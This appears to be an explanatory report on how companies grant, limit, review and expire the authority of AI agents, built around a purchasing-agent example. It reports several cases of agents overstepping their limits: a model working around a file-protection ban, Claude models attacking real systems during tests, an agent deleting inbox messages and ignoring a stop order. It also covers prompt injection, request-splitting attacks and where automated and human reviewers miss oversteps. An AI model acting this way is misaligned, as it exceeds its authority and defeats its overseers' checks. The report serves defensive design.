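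Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness. They also overstepped in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed the task, and combinations that finished more tasks did not overstep less. More reasoning did not reliably reduce overstepping either. The rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort, and with higher effort it rose in some combinations and fell in others.

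The rate of overstepping in routine tasks, such as ordering screws, is probably much lower than the headline figure, because Zhang and colleagues built their tasks from known failures and put some pressure on the agent in each. They read too much into the figure when they take it to mean that a user who delegates five tasks can expect overstepping in one of them. However, the test may miss kinds of overstepping that develop over days, because they counted only the actions they had listed in advance and limited each run to five minutes.

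In 87 matched pairs of tasks that differed in the source of pressure, agents overstepped their authority in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% under malicious instructions planted in the material they read. Ordinary pressure included vague requests, shortcuts that took fewer steps than the permitted route, and people without authority who made an action sound reasonable. For example, a workshop foreman might write to the purchasing agent that everyone would be happy if it just ordered the timber, and a company that screens incoming messages for attacks would let that message through.

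Whether overstepping would do direct damage made less difference. In 91 pairs that differed in this respect, the overstepping rate was 17.9% with damage and 20.8% without, a gap that could be chance. Over a third of all the overstepping occurred in tasks without direct damage, so a safety test that checked only for damage would have missed it.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The association remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, harness, effort and type of task. But they did not control which agents asked, and an agent may ask because it has already noticed a boundary. The simulated user also replied every time and refused everything on the forbidden list, whereas a head of purchasing with 200 messages waiting might miss a request or approve something forbidden. The researchers call for studies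 with real people before anyone treats asking as the cause.

Instructions can also be ambiguous enough that judges disagree about whether an agent exceeded them. In one task, a performer asked an AI agent to send show dates to a booking agent, and it also sent the venues, cities and ticket tiers. A human judge considered this overstepping, but the AI judge did not.

### How much a written ban helps

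Two studies of coding agents tested whether clearer wording helps. One of them, *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026), gave agents harmless jobs such as tidying a folder and checked whether they did more than asked, such as deleting the only copy of a password file. In 76 matched scenarios, agents overstepped 0–4% of the time with a paragraph stating what the user had agreed to, and 16–21% of the time without it, depending on the model. The effect was much smaller in the full set of 500 scenarios, which varied several other features at once. For one model, it was 17.1 percentage points in the matched scenarios and 2.6 in the full set.

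The choice of harness mattered more in that study. OpenHands, which stopped to ask before continuing, had rates of 0.2% to 4.5%, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for three more permissive products, and it completed slightly more tasks. But the comparison excludes OpenHands runs that timed out, which may make its results look better than they were. In AuthorizationBench, OpenHands agents overstepped about as often as the others, so the advantage seems to depend on the version, the settings or the tasks.

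Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested an outright ban. They took 100 real coding sessions and had another model continue each one, playing the user and simulating the computer's responses. In one scenario, the agent needed to edit a file and found it protected against changes. With no rule about such files, the three models tried to get around the protection in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions. When the researchers added a written rule against this, two models stopped completely, but the third, Kimi K3, still tried in 13 sessions. In one of those, it called the rule a "hard constraint" and concluded that it needed to work around it.

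A written ban is worth having, but a company that relies on it alone is trusting its model to behave like the two that stopped. The experiment also shows a weakness in some technical limits, since the agent's own account could remove the file protection. Similarly, if the purchasing agent can edit the approved supplier list, the list does not limit it. The company has to keep the mandate, the list and the proxy's settings where the agent's login cannot change them.

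Limits that an agent cannot change can greatly improve its compliance with policy. Tallam cites a system by Palumbo and colleagues that traces which messages and results led to each action and checks them against fixed rules. The system raised compliance from 48% to 93% across several leading models.

Security tests in 2026 showed that agents can act on real systems beyond their authority. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told that their surroundings were simulated, and they were authorised to attack only simulated targets, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, where they could reach real ones. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the systems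 were real and carried on with the task. Better judgement by the models would have helped, but a test network with no route to the internet would have contained them whatever they concluded about their surroundings.

### Agents that pass work to other agents

An agent that hands part of its job to another agent must also give it some authority. The usual rule is that the second agent cannot receive more authority than the first one has. In Mandato, a sub-mandate cannot cover more actions than the mandate above it, drop any of its conditions, end later or weaken its oversight. If the purchasing agent needs confirmation to buy steel, it cannot let a helper buy steel without confirmation. Anyone checking the helper's order has to follow the signatures back to the company, because the last document in the chain does not prove the helper's authority by itself.

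Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, add that each agent needs its own identity, so that the records show whether an employee or her agent acted. They treat delegation as a contract, with software checking its terms at every request. For example, an employee might let an agent read her mailbox only while it operates inside the company's network. The permission stops working when the agent leaves that network, without anyone having to cancel it.

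Limits usually come from several parties. Zhou and Zhang describe users granting authority within an organisation's policy and within constraints set by whoever owns the data or service. An action has to satisfy all these limits, so the agent's real authority is their overlap. If the mandate allows $10,000 for screws, the workshop has $3,000 left in its budget and the supplier extends $7,000 of credit, the agent can order $3,000 worth. The overlap may be empty. If the safety department approves two suppliers of solvent and the finance department has blocked both, the agent cannot buy solvent, even though nobody decided to prohibit the purchase.

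The shrinking rule also limits each sub-grant only to the size of its parent, without limiting the total. Suppose the purchasing agent could delegate ordering and gave three helpers $150,000 a month each. No helper would have more than the purchasing agent's own quota, but together they could spend $450,000 a month. Preventing this requires a shared counter that every order draws on. Racioppi lists how quotas and delegation interact among Mandato's unsolved design questions.

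### A chain of three agents

It can become unclear who is responsible even when every step seems reasonable. Suppose the head of purchasing asks the purchasing agent for quotations on an unusual steel frame. The purchasing agent passes the enquiry and the drawings to a sourcing agent. A promising supplier is German, so the sourcing agent sends the drawings to a translation agent run by another firm, which stores them on its own servers. The drawings belong to a customer who had asked the furniture company to keep them confidential.

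Nobody in this chain decided to disclose the drawings. The head of purchasing wanted prices, the purchasing agent delegated a search, the sourcing agent needed a translation, and the translation firm served a client. The sourcing agent had access to the drawings, but, as Zhou and Zhang point out, access to a document need not include authority to send it on. An agent that uses an outside service needs separate permission to show it the material.

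The wording of the sub-grant determines how easily the company can tell which agent was at fault. If the purchasing agent had given the sourcing agent a list of permissions that did not include sending drawings to a translator, a proxy would have blocked the transfer. If it wrote only "get quotations for this frame", the sourcing agent had to guess what the job included, and the company cannot tell whether the purchasing agent granted too much or the sourcing agent took too much. Goals are convenient to pass along a chain of agents, but each agent that receives one has to decide for itself what the goal permits.

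Some disclosures involve no improper step. If the translation firm sees the drawings in one request and a delivery address in another, it might work out that a competitor of one of its other clients is building a new laboratory. Tallam calls this aggregation inference, and cites an attack that splits a legitimate request into individually harmless subtasks that together break security policy. The attack succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios. Checking each action separately cannot catch this, and neither the shrinking rule nor a signature helps. Someone has to consider what a recipient could learn from everything it receives.

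### Withdrawing authority along the chain

If the company withdraws the purchasing agent's grant, every agent below it should lose its authority too. In practice, some activity may continue. Zhou and Zhang note that a helper can keep working after the agent that engaged it has changed its plan, and that stored results can remain available after access to their source ends. Ending the translation agent's authority prevents new transfers, but it does not remove the drawings from the translation firm's servers.

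Withdrawing one agent's authority should not cancel access that someone else granted independently. If the engineering department also uses the sourcing agent under its own grant, the sourcing agent should keep that access when the purchasing agent is cut off. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called VERA that maps who has authorised whom and lets a shared agent keep its access as long as one independent line of authority remains.

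A withdrawal also takes time to reach the proxy. An agent that places 1,000 orders in four hours places about four a minute. If the proxy's list of withdrawn grants is five minutes old, about twenty orders may go out after the head of purchasing has withdrawn the grant. Mandato lets the deployer set a maximum age for this list, after which the proxy refuses everything. A short maximum reduces stray orders, but it also means a brief network fault stops all purchasing.

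A company can make these choices for its own agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, explains how the company loses control as agents cross organisational boundaries. On a shared trading platform, it depends on rules agreed with the other members. On the open internet, there may be no central authority to make or enforce rules. The furniture company can withdraw the sourcing agent's mandate on its own, but it needs the translation firm's cooperation to get the drawings deleted.

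### Proving an agent's authority to outsiders

A supplier that receives an order from the purchasing agent needs to know whether the company authorised it. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, notes that the two organisations may have no prior agreement covering the transaction. When authority passes through several agents, the rule that no agent may pass on more authority than it has often depends on the issuing organisation's own policy, which an outsider cannot verify.

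Much of the work on this problem builds on OAuth, the standard that lets an application act for a user without receiving the user's password. The application gets a token, a digital pass that specifies what it may do. Ibrahim and Li argue that OAuth suits agents poorly, because a token's contents don't change once it is issued and a chain of agents would need several tokens nested inside one another. NIST is more optimistic. It agrees that the standards have to develop, but says organisations can already give agents short-lived, narrowly limited credentials and mostly haven't.

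NIST began its project on agent identity in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It asked basic questions, including whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for one task, and how to issue and cancel its keys. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the project would look for ways to trace each action to the person who delegated the authority for it, mostly by adapting existing standards. A post in August recommended that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, linked to the person or system operating it. The second post in the series, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed in October. NIST plans further guidance and practical resources.

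The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, is discussing many proposals for authorising agents. Its OAuth group met repeatedly in September 2026 to examine whether the OAuth standard's old assumptions hold for agents, and more meetings are planned for October. In *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, Flanagan (2026) warns that discussing a proposal does not mean the group has accepted it. The field is so crowded that two independent proposals are both called AAuth (Flanagan, 2026, *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*).

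*Workload Authorization Grant* (Campbell et al., 2026), a draft with authors from both Anthropic and OpenAI, describes how an agent hosted on a platform could get access to another company's service without an administrator setting up each agent. The service would decide once to trust the platform, which would then vouch for its agents. The draft covers agents acting on their own behalf but not agents acting for a user, which is the harder case for purchasing. Like any individual draft, it has no formal standing at the IETF.

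Tracing actions through a chain of agents is at an earlier stage. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, requested an IETF session on the subject in May. The IETF declined the request in July, but a session took place at its later meeting in San Francisco. Another discussion there was about what an agent's identity refers to. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, distinguishes a piece of software from one running copy of it. If twenty warehouses run the same purchasing agent, a supplier might need to know which copy placed an order, or only that the company takes responsibility for the order.

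Fuller identification can also reduce privacy. Flanagan worries that linking an agent's activities across services could reveal what a person is trying to do, such as look for a new job without their employer finding out. A service can often confirm that an agent has authority without learning whose authority it is. This gives users some privacy, but it does little for a supplier who wants to know whom to invoice.

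MCP is changing faster than these formal standards. A July 2026 revision refined how it handles authorisation in six ways. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* presents these changes as clarifying which systems trust each other. The furniture company could therefore build an enforced grant for its own systems now, but it has no settled way to show a new supplier that its agent may commit the company to $10,000.

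### What a tight grant costs

A tight grant blocks useful actions that nobody foresaw. Suppose a storm closes the port where the company's steel arrives, and the agent finds an inland dealer that has the right steel at a fair price but is not on the approved list. Under the mandate above, the proxy refuses the order without asking anyone, because Mandato refers an action to a person only if a "confirm" permission already covers it. The head of purchasing might have quickly approved the order, but won't know about it unless the agent reports the refusal.

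Such cases are hard to avoid. Zhou and Zhang observe that an agent's plan is often incomplete when someone grants the agent authority, since it may discover which supplier or tool it needs only after seeing some results. Ibrahim and Li conclude that listing every permitted action is infeasible. They would limit the resources an agent can access, reusing the organisation's existing access rules where possible. For instance, an employee's AI assistant could inherit the employee's right to read certain documents.

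Giving the purchasing agent a human buyer's access would save a lot of work, but it could recreate the problem in Bradshaw's scenario. NIST notes that staff permissions tend to accumulate and are often too broad already. The agent should probably be able to read the catalogues and stock records a buyer can, but have a separate list, shorter than the buyer's, of things it can order or change.

Another approach is to match an agent's permissions to its plan. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called MiniScope that selects permissions to cover what an agent proposes to do. This avoids giving the agent far more authority than a short job needs. It does not ensure that the plan is good, however. If the plan included an unnecessary purchase, the agent would get permission to make it.

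There are few figures on how much useful work tight limits prevent. Tallam reports that under one protocol, by Chen, agents carried out 79.5% of actions on their own, referred 6.1% to a person and had 14.4% blocked. For the furniture company, similar rates would mean 61 questions and 144 refusals in a month of 1,000 orders. If half the refused orders were good and each cost $100 to sort out, the company would lose $7,200 a month. But the figures do not measure how many of the blocked actions anyone would have wanted, so the cost could be far higher or close to nothing.

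The company can recover some of the lost flexibility by adding a broad "confirm" permission that lets the agent buy any item from any supplier, up to $60,000, if a person agrees. The agent could then ask the head of purchasing about the inland dealer's steel. Bank details would stay off limits because a different tool handles them. The disadvantage is that every odd purchase the agent proposes would also go to the head of purchasing, whose attention is already the scarcest part of the system. If most of the questions are about ordinary goods from one unlisted supplier, the company should add that supplier to the list so the agent can buy from it without asking.

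## Approval before an agent acts

A "confirm" permission protects the company only if the person confirming examines the request. How well they examine it depends on what the system shows them, how often they receive requests, and whether the requests come before or during the work. Four arrangements are common, and a deployer can combine them.

| Arrangement | What the reviewer sees | How long the agent waits | How the check usually fails |
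|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | The next action, such as one order | Until the person answers, every time | The person stops reading, or the request omits what makes the action harmful |
| An automated reviewer decides and escalates | The user's instructions and the agent's actions | Briefly, unless the case goes to a person | The reviewer mistakes a vague request for permission |
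| A person approves a plan | The intended steps | Once, before the work starts | The plan omits something, or the person adopts the agent's assumptions |
| A person watches and interrupts | A running record of the work | Not at all | The person notices too late |

### A person approves each action

Suppose the purchasing agent prepares a $9,000 order for timber. The system shows the head of purchasing a short description and two buttons, and the agent waits until they press one. Reading the request takes seconds, so most of the wait is time the request spends in a queue.

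*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the content of an approval request affects people's decisions. Each of 80 volunteers judged 12 actions proposed by an agent, half of which broke an instruction from the user. Volunteers who saw only a short description approved 55% of the actions that broke an instruction, and took a median of 16 seconds per decision. They approved 43% when they saw the exact details of the action, and 33% when they also saw the user's original instruction and a full log, but the median time with all this information was 39 seconds.

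A final version gave the same facts as the log in a more useful order. It quoted the instruction, showed the exact action and stated in one place what the action would do, given the earlier steps. Volunteers who used it approved 24% of the harmful actions and took 33 seconds. The difference in approvals between this version and the plain log could be due to chance, so most of the improvement came from showing people the information at all. Approval of harmless actions also fell, from 92% with the short description to 86% with the final version.

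The extra information matters most when harm builds up over several steps. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent copies the individual invoices into a file and later asks permission to send it to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what went into the file. Even with the best version, volunteers approved 7 of 30 harmful actions when the harm depended on a chain of several steps, the same number as with the log.

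In practice, approval requests often show users too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 review of 290 reports of agents damaging people's files, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. Some users accept that risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of requests in a session.

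Other users keep the requests on but stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests, but that figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, since most of the requests are probably harmless. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A long run of approvals therefore doesn't necessarily mean that someone trusts the agent.

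Asking for approval too often weakens the check on the requests that matter. In an example from *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a reviewer approves a malicious action after about three hundred harmless ones.

### A test with 1,053 people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a study that measured this directly. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work with a coding agent in a test environment, approving or refusing its commands. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the vendor was measuring.

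People refused the dangerous command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People's refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat.

Fatigue explains only part of this, because around five in six testers approved a clearly dangerous command before they had much time to get tired. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the $15 check in the earlier break-even example would be worth making only if the potential loss exceeded about $11,000.

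The testers would also have added almost nothing to the automated reviewer. They caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. If equally inattentive people had checked everything that auto mode let through, the combined catch rate would have been 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and it published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default on most of its plans. It has a commercial interest in the answer, because customers get more work out of an agent that stops less often. The testers also worked in an environment where nothing could break, and a developer responsible for a live customer database might read requests more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew about the evaluation, which should have made them more careful than usual.

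Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose which mode to work in, and the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

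### How an automated reviewer decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes the reviewer's design. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect afterwards. A separate model reviews most other actions, and it receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions.

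The designers hid the agent's own explanations from the reviewer so that the agent could not argue the reviewer into a bad decision. They also hid the output of the agent's tools, since it might contain planted instructions. As a result, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked the job up or guessed. But when Anthropic included the hidden text, the reviewer got worse at spotting oversteps. When Anthropic hid the user's messages along with the explanations and tool output, the reviewer missed the fewest oversteps but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

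The review has two stages. A fast filter first allows or blocks each action, erring towards blocking. If the filter blocks an action, the model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides. Anthropic measured the review's errors on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real oversteps missed |
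|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage reviews only the actions that the filter has stopped. It can release harmless ones, but it sometimes releases an overstep too, and it cannot catch oversteps that the filter missed. Its value depends on how common oversteps are and how much harm they do. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is an overstep. Over 10,000 actions, the second stage releases about 810 harmless actions that the filter had stopped and lets through about one more overstep. The company should prefer the strict filter only if a missed overstep does around 800 times as much harm as a needless block.

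A needless block usually does little harm in Claude Code, because the agent receives the reviewer's reason and tries a safer method. An overstep that wipes a customer database could easily do more harm than 800 retries. A deployer could therefore use both stages for most actions but the strict filter alone for irreversible ones, sending any it blocks to a person.

The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out any overstep that nobody noticed. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a far higher miss rate in the test mentioned earlier, which used deliberately ambiguous tasks.

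In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, if the head of purchasing tells an agent to "sort out the steel shortage" and the agent prepares a non-returnable $40,000 order, a similar reviewer might see that the order is risky but still treat the message as permission. Anthropic had not found a change to the reviewer's instructions that fixed this without doing more harm than good. It said that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and repeated that advice in August.

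In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post responding to the August figures, Simon Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries most about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to an agent in material it reads, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about it.

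Anthropic had commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test this, and none of the firm's 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models with auto mode on. But even with no reviewer, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the test could show little about how much auto mode helps. Willison would rather find a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. This works even when the reviewer is wrong, but an agent that must place orders needs access to the ordering system.

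### What people do with escalated cases

Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. If nobody is there to ask, the program stops. This kind of escalation depends on the judgment of the person who answers.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided whether to approve each action. A second group decided only on the ten actions that a model had escalated, which included all seven that went too far.

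The model therefore missed no oversteps, but the people who received its escalated cases approved 46% of them, compared with 40% among people who judged every action. Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes. More than four in five people in each group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. About two in five let it read private messages, which is harder to explain.

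A third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved two thirds of the oversteps they saw. They had approved 133 of the 148 oversteps that went ahead. Marking nearly everything "confirm" in a grant has the same weakness, because it postpones decisions the grant should settle.

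### A person approves a plan

An agent can instead set out the whole job before it starts. For a large laboratory order, the purchasing agent might list the materials, the suppliers it intends to use and the expected cost. The head of purchasing changes or approves the list, and the agent then works without stopping unless it has to depart from the list.

People seem to engage more with plans than with single actions. In Anthropic's August figures, Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they saw and 3% of the individual requests. These rates don't measure how often users catch problems. A plan contains more to disagree with, and users may reject a safe one because they prefer a different approach. Still, users who reject about two plans in five must be reading at least some of them.

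Unlike a single request, a plan can be too vague or go out of date. An approved plan to "buy steel from the cheapest suitable dealer" leaves the agent to decide what is suitable, and the head of purchasing may discover only later that the agent ignored delivery times. If the port closes after approval, the agent has to come back with a new plan or act on one that nobody has approved.

The person approving a plan may also adopt the agent's assumptions without noticing. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) notes that people usually assume experts who hand work to an agent still make the important decisions. The paper behind that post, *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested this assumption in a randomised trial with 50 professional analysts.

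Each analyst used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They made four analytical choices with two defensible options each, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent, and also decided whether to recommend expanding or ending the programme. For each analyst and each of these five decisions, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips.

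On the four analytical choices, the analysts took the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The agent's preference also made them much more likely to abandon a side they had already taken. Its direct effect on their final recommendation was smaller and could have been chance, but the agent still influenced that recommendation through the earlier choices. Its randomly assigned preferences on those choices correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

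More than half of them rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

The trial shows that a reviewer's agreement is weak evidence of independent judgement. It did not test how often analysts would accept bad advice, because both options were always defensible. A purchasing plan involves similar choices between defensible options, such as whether to compare suppliers by price or by total cost over five years.

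Stephen D. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, suggests instructing the agent to state such choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. The head of purchasing could also choose the basis for comparison before seeing the agent's plan. Since the analysts often switched sides, choosing it early would probably help only if changing it later required a written reason.

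### A person watches and interrupts

With this arrangement, the agent starts work immediately and a person follows its progress, stepping in to correct or stop it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of usage up to early 2026, found that people move towards it as they gain experience. Newer users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% among new users. A turn is a stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

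Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work and intervening when necessary. That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction, and an agent that never stops to ask gives people more chances to interrupt it. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of cases). Another 17% of interruptions occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures do not measure how often an interruption prevented harm.

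Agents also stop on their own to ask the user. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In AuthorizationBench, the agents that consulted the user overstepped their authority less. But an agent that is confidently wrong won't stop to ask, so this gives no protection against its mistakes.

The main weakness of watching an agent is that the person reacts after it has acted. At four orders a minute, the purchasing agent would send 40 orders while its supervisor was away for ten minutes. Yan cites a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

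Watching agents also takes a lot of time if people read all the output. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Staff responded by building tools to monitor the work, which moves part of the watching back to software.

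Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of automation weakens the skills that oversight requires. For example, a head of purchasing who has not compared steel quotations for two years may not recognise a bad one.

### Fewer and larger decisions

All this favours asking people to make fewer decisions, giving them more information for each, and asking just before an action becomes irreversible. If the head of purchasing spends 16 seconds on each of 1,000 orders a month, the approvals take about four and a half hours. Reviewing only the 50 most important orders in the same time would allow more than five minutes for each, long enough to read the return terms and phone the supplier.

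Such a policy would not interrupt most of the work that agents do. In Anthropic's usage study, only 0.8% of the actions that agents took through its public interface appeared irreversible. A model classified the actions, and nearly half of them were in software engineering, where people can often undo a change. The share could be much higher in purchasing, but the furniture company can still identify orders that a supplier will not take back.

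Yan's experiment suggests that cutting the number of requests may not help much on its own. People who saw ten requests did no better at refusing oversteps than people who saw eighteen. Eighteen is too few to tire most people, so this does not contradict the findings on fatigue, but it suggests that many people approve oversteps for reasons other than fatigue. They may think the action sounds helpful, or may not remember exactly what they asked for, so the requests themselves also have to improve.

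The company could have the agent group its steel and timber orders into two batches a week. The agent would request quotations, compare them and draft the orders without approval. The head of purchasing would then see each workshop request in its original wording beside the exact order, the total cost and the cancellation deadline. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly recommends that permission requests show whether the user could recover from the action. If a price or supplier changed after approval, the system would ask for approval again.

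Reviewing orders in batches can also reveal harm that builds up. Ten $4,000 orders to a new supplier might each look ordinary, but a reviewer who sees them together should question sending $40,000 to an unknown firm. Batching does delay orders, by just under two days on average if there are two evenly spaced batches a week. That hardly matters for steel that takes three weeks to arrive, but it is a serious problem if production has stopped, so the company would need a separate route for urgent orders.

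### Approval and responsibility

Anthropic's usage study opposes rules requiring a person to approve every action, because they would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Its evidence supports this position if approval is only meant to catch errors. But Mitchell and colleagues point out that people also want human oversight to meet legal duties and put ethical priorities into practice.

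A formal approval can be useful even if it catches few mistakes. It identifies who is responsible for the decision, so the finance director knows whom to question about the steel purchase, and a wronged supplier isn't told that the software did it. Someone who knows they will be held responsible may also refuse to switch on a badly configured agent. Where the law requires human oversight, the company may have to keep a person in the process.

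But accountability requires an explanation as well as a named person. If the finance director asks about one order out of 1,000, the head of purchasing may only be able to say that they pressed a button. The analysts' trial suggests that even someone who explains a decision fluently may be repeating the agent's argument. Holding someone responsible for decisions they had no real chance to examine also lets whoever designed the process avoid blame for it.

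The company can assign responsibility for 1,000 orders without requiring a signature on each. By signing the mandate, the head of purchasing takes responsibility for the orders the agent places unattended, so only a few dozen need individual approval. If four tonnes of printer paper arrive, the finance director can ask the head of purchasing why the mandate allowed it. The head of purchasing will have had enough time to think about that decision.

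## Expiry and renewal of authority

The purchasing agent's mandate runs from 1 January to 31 March. Even if the head of purchasing chose every limit sensibly in January, the mandate may be a bad one by March because the facts behind it have changed. An expiry date forces someone to review the mandate.

### How a good grant goes stale

The simplest reason for authority to expire is that the task has ended. Suppose a company lets an AI agent buy custom glass for one large laboratory. Once the laboratory opens, nobody needs the permission, but an attacker who takes over the agent could still use the permission to spend the company's money.

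In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested Portico, a system that withdraws a coding agent's temporary permissions when the agent finishes the subtask that needed them. A comparison system gave the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Portico refused all ten later attempts to reuse an old permission, while the comparison system allowed all ten. Portico was designed to refuse such attempts, so the more useful finding is that agents completed tasks equally often under both systems.

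A model update can change how the agent interprets instructions that nobody has edited. The agent's data can also go out of date. A supplier that was financially sound in January may be close to bankruptcy in March and still be on the approved list. The agent's sponsor, the employee who vouches for it, may leave. If the head of purchasing resigns in February, the mandate stays in effect, but the finance director has lost the person who could explain it.

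*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) sorts the changes that can make a grant of authority out of date into six overlapping kinds. The examples apply them to the purchasing agent.

| Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|
| Control state | The provider replaces the model, or the agent saves a new rule about choosing dealers |
| Capability | The ordering system gains a function for paying suppliers in advance |
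| Delegation | The agent starts using an outside sourcing agent |
| Task phase | The agent moves from comparing quotations to placing orders |
| Trust context | Text from a supplier's website enters the agent's lasting memory |
| Enforcement | Someone loosens the rules on which orders need confirmation |

A company that watches only the agent's list of tools would miss when the agent goes from comparing quotations to placing orders, because the agent and its tools stay the same.

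Many updates are harmless, so ending a grant of authority after every change would be wasteful. Zhang and Zhang propose that each grant list the kinds of change that leave it in force, and that any other change suspend it. Each grant also sets a fixed ceiling on the agent's authority. A good record can justify activating more of the authority below the ceiling, but only a new decision by the user can raise the ceiling, because the agent helps to produce its own record. The paper proves that actions stay below the ceiling if the enforcement works as assumed, but it does not measure how often real grants become outdated.

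### Credentials, tasks and permissions

Companies often confuse three things that can expire. A credential is the digital pass that the purchasing agent presents to the ordering system, and it might last an hour. A task is a piece of work, such as buying steel for one customer, and might last three weeks. An institutional permission is the company's decision that the agent may buy steel at all, and might last three months.

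An agent's permission can last until the end of March while its credential expires after an hour. A thief who copies the credential in January can then use it for an hour at most, and the head of purchasing doesn't have to reconsider the permission every hour. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) favour combining a lasting record of the agent's identity with short-lived, narrow authority.

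Renewing an agent's credential confirms that the agent can still identify itself, but not that anyone still wants it to do its task, such as buying steel. Software can renew a one-hour credential for years without anyone reconsidering the permission behind it, and a security report that counted only credentials would make the agent's authority look tightly controlled.

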